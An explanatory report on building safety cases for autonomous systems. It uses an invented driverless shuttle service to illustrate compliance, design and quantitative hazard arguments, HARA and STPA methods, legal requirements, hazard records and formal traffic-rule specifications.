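# Combining compliance, design and hazard-analysis arguments in AI safety cases

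## What a safety case is and the three arguments it can use

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to open a service to the public. An independent assessor then judges the safety case, and a regulator or a board of directors makes the decision.

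Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces safety cases to three industrial disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Until then, developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly assured safety by following set design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts critics' objection that such rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases have since spread to railways, aviation, medical devices, defence and cars, but having one does not guarantee safety. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, found that its safety case had missed the key dangers and concluded that a careful one would have saved the aircraft.

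International vehicle law is beginning to include safety cases for driverless vehicles. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules comprise two instruments, both centred on a safety case, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One of them, a UN Regulation, is still pending. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the Regulation will be considered adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object.

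An invented shuttle service illustrates how a safety case works. A town runs 20 driverless eight-seat shuttles on a fixed route at up to 30 km/h. The shuttles use a machine-learned pedestrian detector, a program that learned from examples to recognise people in sensor data. Staff in a remote assistance centre step in when a shuttle needs help. Each shuttle runs 3,000 hours a year, a little over eight hours a day, so the fleet runs 60,000 hours a year. The shuttles' operational design domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and traffic in which they are meant to work.

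### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the brakes can hold a full shuttle on the steepest part of the route". The evidence might be a set of test records. The argument is the reason those records support the claim, which here is that the tests used the same brakes, load and slope as the real service. The context specifies what the claim is about, such as the version of the shuttle and the route.

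This scheme goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described the parts of everyday and scientific arguments in the 1950s. Most safety arguments are inductive, meaning the evidence makes the claim probable but doesn't prove it. Engineers often draw them as diagrams, most commonly in the Goal Structuring Notation, where a claim is a "goal", an argument is a "strategy" and a piece of evidence is a "solution".

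Large claims rest on smaller ones, so a safety case has the shape of a tree. Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and notes on context say which pump, what counts as routine and what counts as adequate. Below it stands one claim for each hazard: blood sugar that falls too low, blood sugar that rises too high, and infection. A small tree for the shuttles could look like this:

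- Top claim: the shuttle service is safe enough to carry passengers on the town route.
  - Context: the 20 shuttles as built, the mapped route, the operational design domain and a written definition of "safe enough".
  - Argument: the operator has identified the credible hazards and keeps each of them under control.
    - Claim: every shuttle keeps to the speed limit. Evidence: tests of the speed control, and speed logs.
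    - Claim: a shuttle stops safely when heavy rain begins. Evidence: trials on a wet test track, and drills in the remote assistance centre.
    - Claim: the shuttles rarely injure pedestrians. Evidence: an estimate of the injury rate, with the data behind it.

A real case would have many more branches, each continuing down to evidence. Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof for the top claim on the developer and treat the system as unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise.

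### Hazard, risk and acceptable risk

A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to an accident. A shuttle moving toward a pedestrian its detector has missed is a hazard, even if the pedestrian jumps back in time. Risk combines the expected frequency of a harm with its severity. A safety requirement states what the system or its operator must do or avoid to control a hazard.

Any vehicle on a public road carries some risk. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, report wide agreement among engineers of automated vehicles that safety means the absence of unreasonable risk. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". That definition doesn't set a limit for a given system, so each system also needs an acceptance criterion, which is the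 rule for judging whether a remaining risk is tolerable.

Acceptance criteria take different forms. The insulin pump's makers must reduce every risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Buhl and colleagues sketch a numerical criterion for a highly capable AI model, under which the risk is unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million per year. The new UN rules compare the automated system with a competent human driver. This comparison is easy to explain to the public, but Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, warn that it may mislead, because people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from an ordinary one. Autonomy also brings new risks to weigh against its benefits, and ethical questions that engineering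 cannot settle. They therefore take a definition of "sufficiently safe" as given.

### Three arguments for a safety requirement

A compliance argument holds that the system meets a requirement because it obeys a binding law or regulation. It suits speed limits because the authorities have already decided what speed is tolerable on each street, so the operator only has to show that the shuttles never exceed it. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes legal requirements with a metric and a reference value, which can be tested as pass or fail, from "soft" ones, for which the safety case must add convincing reasoning and quantified evidence. A duty to drive with due care would be soft. Obeying the limit also doesn't guarantee a safe speed, since a shuttle can drive at a legal speed and still be too fast for a street full of market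 stalls.

A traffic code written for human drivers is unlikely to cover what a driverless shuttle should do when heavy rain starts to blind its sensors. Here the operator can use a design argument to show that named functions of the system, together with operating procedures, prevent the hazard or limit its harm. A rain sensor detects that the weather has left the operational design domain. The driving software slows the shuttle and stops it at a safe place. Staff in the remote assistance centre see the alert, talk to the passengers and arrange other transport. The argument has to cover every step and the handovers between steps, including whether the shuttle can still detect people during the last metres before it stops. Hawkins and colleagues give such situations a separate branch in the claim tree, with evidence that the system detects when it is reaching the limit of its operating conditions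 and leaves them safely.

Quantitative hazard analysis estimates how often a hazard leads to harm and compares the result with a numerical target. It suits claims that no law or single function can guarantee, such as that the shuttles will rarely injure pedestrians. The estimate would draw on how often people step into the path of a vehicle, how often the detector misses them, and how often a miss ends in an injury. A town council can picture the resulting rate more easily as the time between injuries. If the fleet drives 60,000 hours a year, one injury per million hours would mean one in about 17 years, and one per 60,000 hours would mean one every year. The estimate is only as accurate as its inputs, some of which are hard to obtain before the service has run.

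### Law and standards, product and process

A conformance argument has the same form as a compliance argument but concerns a standard or code that the company follows voluntarily. If the shuttle operator chooses to follow UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, it argues from conformance. If the town later makes UL 4600 a condition of the operating permit, the same evidence supports a compliance argument. Some guidance treats compliance as a part of conformance, but Loba and colleagues keep them apart because a company has no choice about which laws bind it but must explain its choice of standards, and automated driving has no agreed list of relevant standards.

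Safety engineers also distinguish arguments by what the evidence describes. A product argument appeals to features of the system itself, such as the measured stopping distance of a shuttle. A process argument appeals to how people developed and assessed the system, such as having trained staff label the images and an independent team review the tests. Process evidence is indirect because a careful team can still build an unsafe shuttle, so good process mainly gives a reader grounds to trust the product evidence. In *Safety Justification Frameworks* (2012), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues said that a case based purely on behaviour would need no claims about process. Buhl and colleagues likewise require a safety case to end in a claim about outcomes, and hold that adherence to standards cannot replace that claim.

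For the shuttles, the distinction between compliance and design does not quite match the one between process and product. A law that requires a safety management system concerns the process, but a speed limit concerns the vehicle on the road, so evidence of obeying it is product evidence. Loba and colleagues, by contrast, place both compliance and conformance under the process argument.

### How the division compares with published ones

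The division into compliance, design and quantitative arguments is a working classification. European railway law has three comparable principles for accepting a risk: codes of practice, comparison with a similar system, and explicit risk estimation. The closest match in the research literature comes from Bishop and colleagues, who wrote about control software in nuclear plants. Their rule-based approach shows that a system follows accepted standards, their goal-based approach that it behaves as intended, and their risk-informed approach that unacceptable behaviour is unlikely and remaining risks are tolerable.

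The match is not exact. A risk-informed argument can list hazards and deal with each one without any numbers, which would make it partly a design argument in this report's terms. A goal-based argument can include a claim about reliability, which needs numbers. Bishop and colleagues also expect the approaches to be used together to support a single claim. Their example is a specification for software that must keep a plant in a safe condition. The rule-based part cites standards for writing specifications and would typically not mention the safe condition. The goal-based part shows that the specification guarantees the safe condition, for instance by using a model of the plant. The risk-informed part is a search for unsafe behaviour that the specification might allow. Information gathered for one part can often be used in another.

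Other papers classify arguments differently. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, sort them by their logic into deterministic, probabilistic and qualitative arguments, and prefer them in that order, other things being equal. Compliance with safety standards is a qualitative argument, the least preferred kind. A design argument can be any of the three, depending on whether its evidence is a formal proof, a failure rate or the experience of the staff. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, list five types of argument for AI, including normative and risk-based ones, and say that real cases will mix them.

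### Why machine learning strains all three

Traditional safety engineering assumes that people wrote the software to a specification. The shuttle's detector instead learned to tell a child from a litter bin using training data, and engineers can hardly extract the rules it learned. No one could write a complete specification either, since pedestrians include wheelchair users, people in carnival costumes and people carrying mattresses. Engineers call an environment like the town an open context, meaning that it is too complex, unpredictable or changeable to specify fully at design time. Loba and colleagues describe the consequence as a chain in which gaps in knowledge lead to incomplete requirements, which lead to incomplete tests.

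Compliance and conformance arguments are weaker for AI because many rules assume ordinary programming. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, examined the standards that support European machinery law. These standards assign each safety function a safety integrity level, which rises with the risk, and list suitable development measures for each level in tables. The tables do not fit the way engineers build neural networks. They are also hard to extend, because the standards do not specify how effective the existing software measures are, which leaves no basis for choosing equivalent ones for AI. The draft UN rules on automated driving, by contrast, rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs. To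 comply, a manufacturer will therefore probably need design and quantitative arguments as well.

The missing specification is a problem for a design argument. Even a function that does exactly what its specification demands can be dangerous in a situation nobody foresaw. Adler and Klaes mention an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat, which works only if their clothing lets enough heat through. The shuttle's detector may depend on similar assumptions that no engineer stated. If most of its training images show people in dry weather, it might perform worst on hooded people under umbrellas, just when the rain procedure relies on it. Retraining can improve detection of hooded people but also change the detector's behaviour in other situations, so earlier test results may no longer hold.

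Numbers are also harder to obtain. Hardware parts wear out and fail at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software faults are systematic, meaning the same conditions produce the same mistake, and the standards that Adler and Klaes studied apply their probability targets only to random hardware faults. The strictest integrity level allows one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, while Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned classifiers on common tasks at between one in ten and one in 1,000. A shuttle captures several images of each pedestrian, which helps, but less than multiplying the error rates would suggest. If the detector misses a person in one image out of 100, three misses in a row would happen once in a million if they were independent. But if a dark coat at dusk causes the first miss, it will probably cause the next two, so the true figure may stay close to one in 100.

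## Turning hazards and laws into a list of requirements

Each of the three arguments supports a particular requirement, so the shuttle operator has to write the requirements before choosing an argument. The operator describes the system, searches for hazards, collects the legal duties, turns both into checkable requirements, and logs them in a hazard record.

### Defining the system

According to the British rail regulator's guide *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (Office of Rail and Road, 2024), a system definition should cover the system's purpose, functions, boundary, interfaces and environment, the safety measures already in place, and the assumptions that limit the analysis. The boundary needs particular care because most hazards arise where a system meets its surroundings.

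For the shuttle service, the boundary includes the 20 vehicles, their software, the remote assistance centre and its staff. Pedestrians, other traffic, the town's traffic lights and the mobile network are outside it. If the operator drew the boundary around the vehicles alone, the analysis would miss a remote assistant who gives a wrong instruction. The definition also includes each party's role. The manufacturer supplies the vehicles and software, the operator runs the service and the town maintains the road. The definition covers normal conditions and abnormal ones, such as a shuttle with a dead sensor or a centre that has lost power.

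The operational design domain needs enough detail to capture differences that affect safety, but not so many categories that their combinations can't be analysed. In Hawkins and colleagues' example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too coarse a category because it doesn't separate children from adults. Where a condition is unknown, such as how crowded the Saturday market gets, the operator records an assumption and checks the assumption once the service is running.

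### Rating a hazard by severity, exposure and controllability

Engineers have several methods for finding hazards. Two of them give quite different views of the same hazard, a shuttle driving toward a pedestrian its detector has missed.

The car industry mostly uses hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which is part of ISO 26262. A team works out how each function of the vehicle could malfunction and pairs each malfunction with a driving situation. *SAFARI* (2026), which tests language models on this task, describes the three scales the team then uses to rate each pair. Severity is the potential harm to the people at risk. Exposure is the probability of meeting the situation in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. Controllability is the ability of the driver or others to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

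Severity runs from S1 to S3, exposure from E1 to E4 and controllability from C1 to C3, with higher numbers being worse. Each scale also has a zero class, and a zero rating on any scale means that no integrity level is needed. A table in the standard turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A, the least demanding, to D. This is equivalent to adding the three digits, where a total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Lower totals get the label QM, for quality management, meaning that ordinary quality control is enough.

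At 30 km/h, a collision could kill an elderly pedestrian, so the team might choose S3. People walk near the route on every trip, which gives E4. The shuttle has no driver to brake, and the pedestrian may not see it coming, which gives C3. The total is 10, or level D. If the shuttle drove through the market at walking pace, the injury would probably be light (S1) and most people could step aside (C2). The total would fall to 7, or level A.

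These ratings are judgements, and they are still open to dispute when a language model makes them. *SAFARI* compared 18 model configurations with a simple set of fixed rules. The rules did better than 12 of the configurations on severity and 13 on controllability, but worse than all of them on exposure.

Controllability also fits a driverless vehicle poorly. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the standard's classes assume an attentive driver. It proposes to assess the system's own fallback capability instead, along with how well other people can anticipate what the vehicle will do. This keeps the scale usable, but the fallback is part of the system under analysis, so a team could lower the integrity level by counting on the fallback before anyone has shown that it works.

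HARA also starts from malfunctions, but a learned detector can miss a person even when every part works as built. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with such shortcomings. However, in the German dissertation *Agiler Lebenszyklusprozess für die modellbasierte Gewährleistung der Betriebssicherheit hochautomatisierter Fahrfunktionen*, Erz (2026) found structural gaps in the two standards and added steps to define the operational design domain, analyse scenarios and bring in legal requirements.

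### Looking for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen without any part breaking. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. The team first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of what each controller commands and what feedback it receives. Next it looks for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, and finally it works out what could cause each one.

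A command can be unsafe in four ways, which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes from the handbook. For the shuttle's command to brake, they could look like this:

- The software doesn't brake, because the detector has missed the pedestrian.
- It brakes when it shouldn't, for instance hard enough for a drifting plastic bag to throw a passenger from a seat.
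- It brakes too late to stop before the crossing.
- It releases the brakes too soon, when a child has walked behind a parked van and is about to come out on the other side.

The remote assistance centre can contribute to the same collision in a less obvious way. Suppose a shuttle stops behind a delivery van and asks for permission to pass. The assistant sees a clear road and approves, but the video runs two seconds late and a pedestrian has just stepped out. The shuttle moves off because its designers had let an approval override a weak detection, after shuttles kept stopping for shadows. The video link, the assistant and the software have all performed as the designers expected. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes such unsafe interactions between correctly working parts as the problem STPA addresses, and notes that the results can become testable requirements.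 Here, one such requirement is that the shuttle must check its path again after any approval.

STPA does not rate how serious or likely a hazard is, so it complements HARA, which does. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses an extended HARA to identify hazards and losses, and STPA to find the commands that lead to them. The same division of work would suit the shuttle operator. STPA can also be used beyond vehicles, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to advanced AI models.

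### A published example from a delivery depot

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) presents a HARA for a system that moves driverless delivery vans around a depot. Sensors around the depot monitor the vans and pedestrians, and a central computer sends each van its path. The vans also have their own obstacle detection and emergency braking.

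The team examined each function with four guide phrases: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. This produced eight hazardous events:

- loss of the van's obstacle detection
- loss of its brakes
- unintended acceleration
- a lost radio link
- a delayed radio link
- blind depot sensors
- a faulty prediction of movements
- an unavailable emergency stop

All eight end in a collision with a pedestrian. The team derived six safety goals from them and rated each goal for two speed ranges, below 10 mph (16 km/h) and from 10 to 25 mph (16 to 40 km/h). The depot limits where people may walk in restricted operation but not in open operation.

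| Safety goal | Slow, restricted | Fast, restricted | Fast, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van detects obstacles and avoids them | QM | QM | B |
| The brakes stop the van despite a single fault | QM | QM | B |
| Speed and acceleration stay within limits | A | A | C |
| The radio link is robust and monitored | QM | QM | A |
| The depot sensors detect obstacles | QM | A | C |
| An emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

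Driving faster with restricted access raised the ratings of only two of the six goals, each from QM to A. All six had their highest ratings when the vans drove fast and people could walk anywhere. Pandey and colleagues recommend starting with slow, restricted operation and extending it in stages. They give no ratings for slow driving where people can walk anywhere, as the town shuttle would do in the market. At 30 km/h on an open street, the shuttle is closest to the last column.

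The B ratings for obstacle detection and brakes look too low. The team justifies them by citing the van's emergency braking, which gives some control even without help from the depot. But in their design, emergency braking needs working brakes and a signal from the obstacle detection, so it can't make up for the loss of either. A reviewer should check the shuttle analysis for the same early credit for a fallback.

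### Collecting duties from law

If the town is in the European Union, the main vehicle rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. National traffic law and the town's operating permit add duties, since the regulation leaves member states free to regulate local transport services.

The regulation's annex of performance requirements, as published in 2022, requires the driving system to obey speed limits and the country's traffic rules. The system must recognise the limits of its operational design domain, such as rain, stop safely when it reaches them and warn the remote operator, if there is one. When stopping after a brake failure, it must allow for the remaining braking power. If the safety concept relies on a remote operator, passengers must be able to call that person. The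 manufacturer must also define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and show that its software update procedures work.

Laws change, so the operator records which version of each one it used. The Commission amended these rules in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The list should also include the pending UN Regulation, because under the United Nations notice it would enter into force on the day it is adopted.

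A list of legal duties can't replace the search for hazards. For example, the 2022 annex covers unlocking and opening the doors in an emergency but has no duty about a door that closes on a passenger's arm. Another rule may cover that hazard, but the operator will look for the rule only if it has thought of the hazard. The Office of Rail and Road therefore requires hazard identification even where a code of practice will control the hazards. The work can then be shorter, because the team can stop once it has checked that the code is relevant, that it completely controls every hazard on the list and that the system doesn't deviate from it.

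### Writing requirements that someone can check

Testers can't measure whether a shuttle meets a requirement like "The shuttle must be careful near crossings." Hawkins and colleagues recommend writing requirements from sentence templates that state a condition and a response. In these templates, "when" introduces an event, "while" a continuing state, and "if" an unwanted event such as a failure. At this stage the requirements describe what the whole vehicle does, and engineers later derive separate requirements for the brakes, sensors and software.

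A requirement that contains a number needs to show the calculation behind it. The depot vans must stop if the radio link fails for more than three seconds. Pandey and colleagues chose this limit because they mistakenly thought a van at 15 mph would travel 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its sensors. The correct distance is about 20 metres, and a reviewer could find the mistake because the team had published its reasoning.

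The shuttle operator's full list would be much longer, but eight requirements are enough to show the different kinds. The service and the figures in the requirements are invented.

| No. | Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Speed limit | A shuttle must never exceed the legal speed limit, or 30 km/h where the legal limit is higher. |
| R2 | Giving way at crossings | When a person is on a marked crossing or waiting to use it, the shuttle must stop before the crossing and stay there until the person has crossed or moved away. |
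| R3 | Pedestrian injury rate | The fleet's rate of pedestrian injuries per operating hour must stay below the operator's numerical target. |
| R4 | Heavy rain | When rain exceeds the limit of the operational design domain, the shuttle must slow down, stop at a safe place within 60 seconds and alert the remote assistance centre. |
| R5 | Door trapping | If a closing door meets an obstruction, it must reopen, and the shuttle must not move until every door is closed and clear. |
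| R6 | Brakes | If any single part of the braking system fails, a full shuttle must still be able to stop from 30 km/h within 20 metres on the steepest part of the route. |
| R7 | Remote help | When a shuttle or passenger calls for help, a remote assistant must answer within 30 seconds, and the shuttle must check its path again before acting on any approval. |
| R8 | Software updates | No shuttle may carry passengers with new software, including a retrained detector, until that version has passed the operator's safety tests. |

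The 2022 EU annex is relevant to seven of the eight requirements. The other, on door trapping, comes only from the hazard search. Some of the wording still needs to be defined. For R2, the operator has to say how a tester can tell a person waiting to cross from one waiting for a friend. R3 has no numerical value yet because the operator must first decide what injury rate is tolerable.

### Keeping a hazard record

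The hazard record connects each hazard to the requirements that control it. The Office of Rail and Road prescribes no format, but expects the record to contain the safety measures, the assumptions behind the system definition, the principle used to judge each risk and the organisation in charge of each hazard. The entry for the missed pedestrian might read:

- **Hazard:** a shuttle drives toward a pedestrian its detector has missed.
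- **Known causes:** poor visibility, an unusual appearance, a sensor fault, or a remote approval based on late video.
- **Requirements:** R1, R2, R3, R4, R7 and R8.
- **Assumption:** the town keeps the street lights at crossings working.
- **Argument:** not yet chosen.
- **Responsible:** the manufacturer for the detector, the operator for remote assistance and the town for the lights.

The operator can't repair street lights itself, so it transfers that duty to the town. The hazard record should show the transfer, and a contract may be needed to make it binding. If the manufacturer keeps its own hazard record, someone has to combine the two records, or a hazard at the interface could appear in neither. The operator updates its record when it discovers a new hazard or an assumption changes.

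### Why nobody can prove the list complete

Engineers can sometimes examine every state of a closed machine with a few switches, because the number of states is limited. Hawkins and colleagues think an urban street has too many scenarios to list them all in detail. Any scenario missing from the list could be hazardous, and the operator would have no measure in place against it. New products and habits also add scenarios after the analysis ends, as electric scooters did.

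The choice of method also limits the list. The depot team began with the functions of its driving system and found eight routes to a pedestrian collision, but its analysis did not cover battery fires or workers caught in van doors. The shuttle operator would also miss door trapping if it analysed only the driving functions.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest a more systematic search that goes through the vehicle's decisions one at a time. For each decision, the team compares what is there with what the system believes is there, and considers every option open to the system. The obvious danger is that the shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian. But it may also stop for a pedestrian who isn't there, and a cyclist close behind could run into it.

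The operator can therefore claim only that it has searched systematically and found the reasonably foreseeable hazards. Independent reviewers can test that claim by looking for omissions, and simulations can cover variations nobody discussed. Records from similar vehicles in service provide a more direct check, because any hazardous situation in them that fits no entry on the list shows that the list is incomplete. If the records contain no such situation, confidence in the list grows with the amount of driving recorded and with how closely those streets resemble the town's.

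## Arguing from compliance with law and standards

When a law covers a hazard, the shuttle operator can argue that obeying the law controls the hazard. The operator finds the binding rule, turns each relevant clause into an engineering requirement, shows that the requirement controls the hazard, and gathers evidence that the shuttles meet it. Where the shuttles can't follow the rule exactly, the operator has to justify the difference. The operator follows the same steps in a conformance argument, which uses a voluntary standard instead of a law.

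It is easy to overlook which hazards a rule controls. If a shuttle reacts within half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h and less than 7 metres from 20 km/h. Obeying a lower limit therefore makes many collisions avoidable and others less severe. But a shuttle that hasn't detected a pedestrian won't brake, so the speed limit controls the hazard of driving too fast for the street and only reduces the harm from failing to detect a pedestrian.

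### Three tests for relying on a code

The Office of Rail and Road sets three conditions for using a standard or rule as a code of practice in a railway risk assessment:

- The railway sector widely accepts the code, or the company justifies it to the assessor.
- The code is relevant to controlling the specific hazard.
- The assessor can obtain the code and check how the company applied it.

These conditions don't bind a road operator, but they are just as useful for the shuttles. Showing that a code is relevant takes the most work. The company has to know its hazards and show that the code addresses them and that applying it controls them. It must also check with the other affected parties that the code covers the intended use. A code from another industry is allowed if the company can show that it works on the railway.

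Suppose the shuttle operator wants to use a code for powered bus doors to support R5, the requirement on door trapping. Bus companies widely use the code, the assessor can buy a copy, and it clearly deals with trapped passengers. It limits the closing force and requires a blocked door to reopen. It also requires a warning light that shows the driver when a door is open, but the shuttle has no driver.

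The Office of Rail and Road accepts a deviation if the company can show at least the same level of safety. The operator could replace the light with an interlock that prevents the shuttle from moving until sensors report every door closed and clear. It would then have to compare the interlock with a driver, who might notice a passenger outside with a thin bag strap caught in the door. If the sensors can miss the strap, the code no longer fully controls the hazard, and the operator would need another code, a comparison with a similar system already in service, or an explicit estimate of the risk.

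### The speed limit, from legal clause to test

To meet R1, a shuttle must stay within the limit that national law and road signs set on each street. Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, signs take precedence over general traffic rules, and instructions from police officers over signs. The operator therefore needs to know the limit at every point on the route and be able to update the shuttle's limit at short notice.

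The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has studied how authorities could supply traffic regulations, including speed limits, as data for automated vehicles. Such data would help with permanent limits, but the shuttle also has to keep its speed below them. Suppose the limit is 30 km/h, the shuttle's speed measurement can be wrong by 3%, and its speed control can overshoot by 1 km/h downhill. A shuttle that aims for 30 km/h will sometimes break the law, but one that aims for 28 km/h will reach at most 29 km/h plus 3%, which is just under 30.

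Temporary signs are harder. If road workers put up a 20 km/h sign, the shuttle has to slow down before it reaches the sign, and with the same margins it should aim for 18 km/h. Slowing from 28 to 18 km/h at a gentle 1.5 m/s² takes about 12 metres, and half a second of processing adds another 4. The camera must therefore read the sign from at least 16 metres away. The engineers might turn this into three requirements:

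- The shuttle must recognise a temporary speed sign from 25 metres away in all weather within its operational design domain.
- If the map, the camera and the town's road-works notices give different limits, the shuttle must follow the lowest one.
- A temporary limit must stay in force until the shuttle passes the sign that ends it.

If the shuttle follows the lowest limit, most mistakes are safe. But the camera may read a sign meant for a side road, and a shuttle that then brakes hard could surprise a cyclist behind it. The shuttle should therefore slow down gently when only one source reports a lower limit and nothing blocks the road.

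To test the speed control, engineers drive empty and full shuttles on a track and check their speed with a calibrated instrument. To test sign recognition, they put up clean, dirty and tilted signs, some half-hidden behind a van, and repeat the tests in rain and at dusk. Once the service is running, each shuttle logs its speed, the limit it is using and the source of that limit. The operator can check the logs against the town's record of road works.

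The evidence for speed control will be stronger than the evidence for sign reading, because speed control is ordinary software with a simple specification, whereas a learned sign reader will miss some signs. The operator can support the sign-reading part of the case with a design argument. The town announces road works the evening before, and the remote assistance centre enters the lower limit in the map. The shuttle would then exceed the limit only if the camera missed the sign and the town or the centre also made a mistake. The hazard record should list the town's duty to announce road works.

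### Vague terms

Many traffic rules contain no number. The German traffic code, for example, requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a system for checking driving decisions made by a language model, uses a formula from earlier research to define this distance:

d = v²/(2a) − v₀²/(2a₀) + v·t

Here v is the speed of the following vehicle, a is its strongest braking and t is its reaction time, while v₀ and a₀ are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle ahead. Suppose a shuttle follows a car, both travelling at 30 km/h. The shuttle reacts in half a second and can brake at 4 m/s², while the car can brake at 8 m/s². The distance is then about 8.5 metres. If the designers limit the shuttle's braking to 3 m/s² to protect passengers without seat belts, the distance rises to about 11.4 metres.

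None of these values is in the traffic code. The engineers who choose them are also deciding what the law means for the shuttle, so the safety case has to justify each value. The formula also omits the word "generally", which the German rule includes to allow exceptions.

Some terms are even harder to put into numbers. FHWA notes that courts may have to settle how a law applies when it depends on reasonableness or the driver's judgement. "Waiting" in R2 poses a similar problem. The operator could define it as standing within a metre of the kerb and facing the road, but that would leave out a wheelchair user who is talking to a friend and then turns to cross. A wider definition might make the shuttle stop for everyone at a bus stop next to the crossing. The operator has to decide which mistake is worse and should agree its definition with the authorities before testing.

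### Exceptions and conflicting rules

A human driver knows that a police officer can wave traffic through a red light. Engineers have to write that exception into the shuttle's software, and the shuttle has to recognise the officer. A British proposal for guidance on the UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require automated vehicles to have strategies for detecting such instructions and responding to them. An officer may ask a vehicle to pull over, give way or avoid a road, using lights, a siren, a written sign or a spoken message. The manufacturer could meet the requirement with help from a remote centre or by letting the officer drive the vehicle.

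Rules can also conflict. The draft UN rules require automated vehicles to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. A shuttle that stops whenever it is unsure about a pedestrian would follow R2 closely but could block the street. Under another British proposal, normal interactions, such as waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, do not count as unreasonable disruption. The operator still has to decide how long a shuttle may wait for a person who stands at a crossing without crossing. When the lawful action isn't the lowest-risk one, a compliance argument alone isn't enough to determine what the shuttle should do.

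### What formal rule languages can do

Researchers can make a rule precise by writing it in temporal logic, a mathematical language with terms such as "always" and "until". *SanDRA* uses this method because a language model may misinterpret traffic rules written in its prompt. It adds the formal rules to each proposed action and checks the result mathematically.

In temporal logic, part of R2 could read:

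always (person at crossing → (shuttle stays out *until* crossing is clear))

Even this short formula is easy to get wrong. In standard temporal logic, "until" means that the crossing must become clear at some point. If a recording ended while someone was still standing there, a checking program would report a violation even though the shuttle had waited correctly. The engineers need a weaker form of "until" that also allows the shuttle to wait indefinitely. They have to choose between the two meanings to write the formula, but could easily miss the difference in the English sentence.

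Once the rules are in this form, software can check planned movements before the shuttle carries them out, search driving logs for violations and find rules that contradict each other. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists research on exceptions and on formal rules for motorways and intersections. It also cites a method for finding the plan that violates the rules least when no plan can satisfy them all, though someone still has to decide which rules matter most.

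Formal rules also depend on what the shuttle detects. If the pedestrian detector misses a person, the crossing counts as clear under the formula and the check finds no violation. A proof that the software always obeys R2 therefore assumes that the detector is right, and the operator needs separate evidence for that assumption.

Translating all traffic law into driving requirements by hand would be slow, especially for a vehicle that crosses many borders. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes using language models to find the legal provisions that apply to a given traffic scenario and derive requirements from them. The town's shuttles have to follow only one country's traffic law and the local rules along a fixed route, so an engineer and a traffic lawyer could derive the requirements by hand or check a list that a language model had drafted.

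### Harmonised standards in Europe

In some areas, European law gives voluntary standards legal weight. The law sets out what a product must achieve, and the European standards bodies write detailed standards for achieving it. Such a standard becomes a harmonised standard when the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may use another method but must then show that it also meets the law. An authority can overturn the presumption with evidence that the product is unsafe.

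The presumption lets a conformance argument support a compliance argument, but only for the requirements that the standard covers. This limit matters for AI under the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The regulation excludes type-approved road vehicles but could apply to a robot arm that plugs charging cables into the shuttles at the depot. If the arm used machine learning to avoid workers, a harmonised standard on emergency stops would support a presumption about the stop button but not about the learned detection of people. Adler and Klaes found that the software tables in existing machinery standards do not fit neural networks.

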